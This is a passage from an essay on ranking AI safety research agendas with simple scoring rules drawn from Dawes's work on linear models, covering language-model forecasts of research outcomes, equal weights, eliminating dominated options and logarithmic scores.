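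*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system built on language models that picked the better of two ideas 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished projects, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If predictions and results both follow normal distributions, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, similar to those for Dawes's formulas for predicting students' grades and ratings. Language models have improved a lot since June 2025, so a newer system might do better.

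The experiment also used 25 human experts as a comparison. Each human prediction combined the views of five experts, who together spent more than 45 minutes on it. A researcher about to spend three months on a project could easily make time to get that much advice.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses far more data. It trains language models to pick the winner in each of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. Leaderboards consist mostly of ideas that worked well enough to publish, so the training data contain few complete failures, which a safety researcher choosing a project also needs to recognise.

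Researchers can compare a grant reviewer's score with a project's later output only if the project went ahead, and most rejected proposals never do. Dawes makes the same point about student admissions, where nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the programme. If reviewers are good at rejecting hopeless proposals but poor at ranking the rest, a study of funded projects would make them look worse than they are.

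Benchmark scores are an early step in a theory of change. A system like this might predict which of two detectors will find more planted flaws, but not whether a company will use the better one. It also cannot compare interpretability with scalable oversight unless the two share a benchmark. These experiments therefore help more with choosing a project than with choosing an agenda.

### Goals that nobody can measure

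Dawes also considered goals without measurable outcomes. An admissions committee might want students who will find fulfilment in their profession, but nobody can define fulfilment precisely, and the committee couldn't assess it until 20 years after the students graduate. He suggested that the committee could still rate applicants by adding up the qualities it expects to help. He had no data on such goals, but he argued that distant outcomes are harder to predict by any method. Intuition would predict as well as formulas only if formulas lost accuracy faster than intuition did as the outcome moved further away, and he knew of no reason to expect that.

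His example of a policy decision is a dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. The two sides argued about particular bullets until researchers separated the aims from the facts. The policymakers named three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. Nobody could agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it.

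The weights mattered less than you would expect from the argument about them, because all but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet. Someone choosing an agenda can likewise start by dropping any option that another matches or beats on every criterion. This step requires no weights or estimate of existential risk.

Equal weights work only if each criterion is correctly counted for or against an option. That was easy for students, since good grades clearly count in a student's favor, but it is harder in AI safety. A method that companies are eager to adopt is more likely to be used, but it may also make their products more powerful. Fast feedback makes success more likely, but it also attracts other researchers who would do the work anyway.

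If a score adds five unrelated criteria with equal weights but counts one of them in the wrong direction, its correlation with the correct score falls from 1 to 0.6. If it counts two in the wrong direction, the correlation falls to 0.2, and the score is nearly useless. A researcher therefore gains more from settling whether a criterion counts for or against an agenda than from working out its exact weight.

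### Payoffs that differ by orders of magnitude

A good method matters more when payoffs are very unequal. The table shows the value of a typical pick (the geometric average) when someone chooses the top-ranked of ten agendas, as a multiple of a typical agenda's value. The calculation applies the correlations for Oregon's admissions committee and for equal weights to the logarithm of each agenda's value.

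| Spread of true values, in orders of magnitude | Correlation of 0.19 | Correlation of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 5.5 times |
| 2 | 3.8 times | 30 times |

Nobody knows whether any method of ranking agendas has a correlation as high as 0.48. But if agendas differ a lot, a method can be worth using even if it usually fails to pick the best one.

Unequal payoffs also make an ordinary score less reliable. In the ellipse experiment, the true values came from multiplying features in pairs, yet adding the features gave a correlation of 0.97. Addition can approximate multiplication this closely when the features vary over a limited range. Addition fails when one option might do 1,000 times as much good as another, because a scale from 1 to 5 is too narrow to show the difference.

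Logarithmic scales, like the ones 80,000 Hours uses for ITN, solve this problem. In the earlier example, counting good answers favoured the data-inspection tool over the hidden-goal detector. Adding the logarithms of the benefit and the chance of success, then subtracting the logarithm of the months needed, favours the detector, which scores −0.35 to the tool's −0.57. This score is simple enough to work out on paper, but it is also an expected-value model with three inputs.

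A more detailed model would add inputs, such as the chance that a company adopts the detector. This input helps if the researcher knows something about companies' plans. Otherwise, it adds another guess. DeMiguel and colleagues found the same limit in finance, where optimising was most likely to beat equal division when there were few assets, and so fewer figures to estimate.
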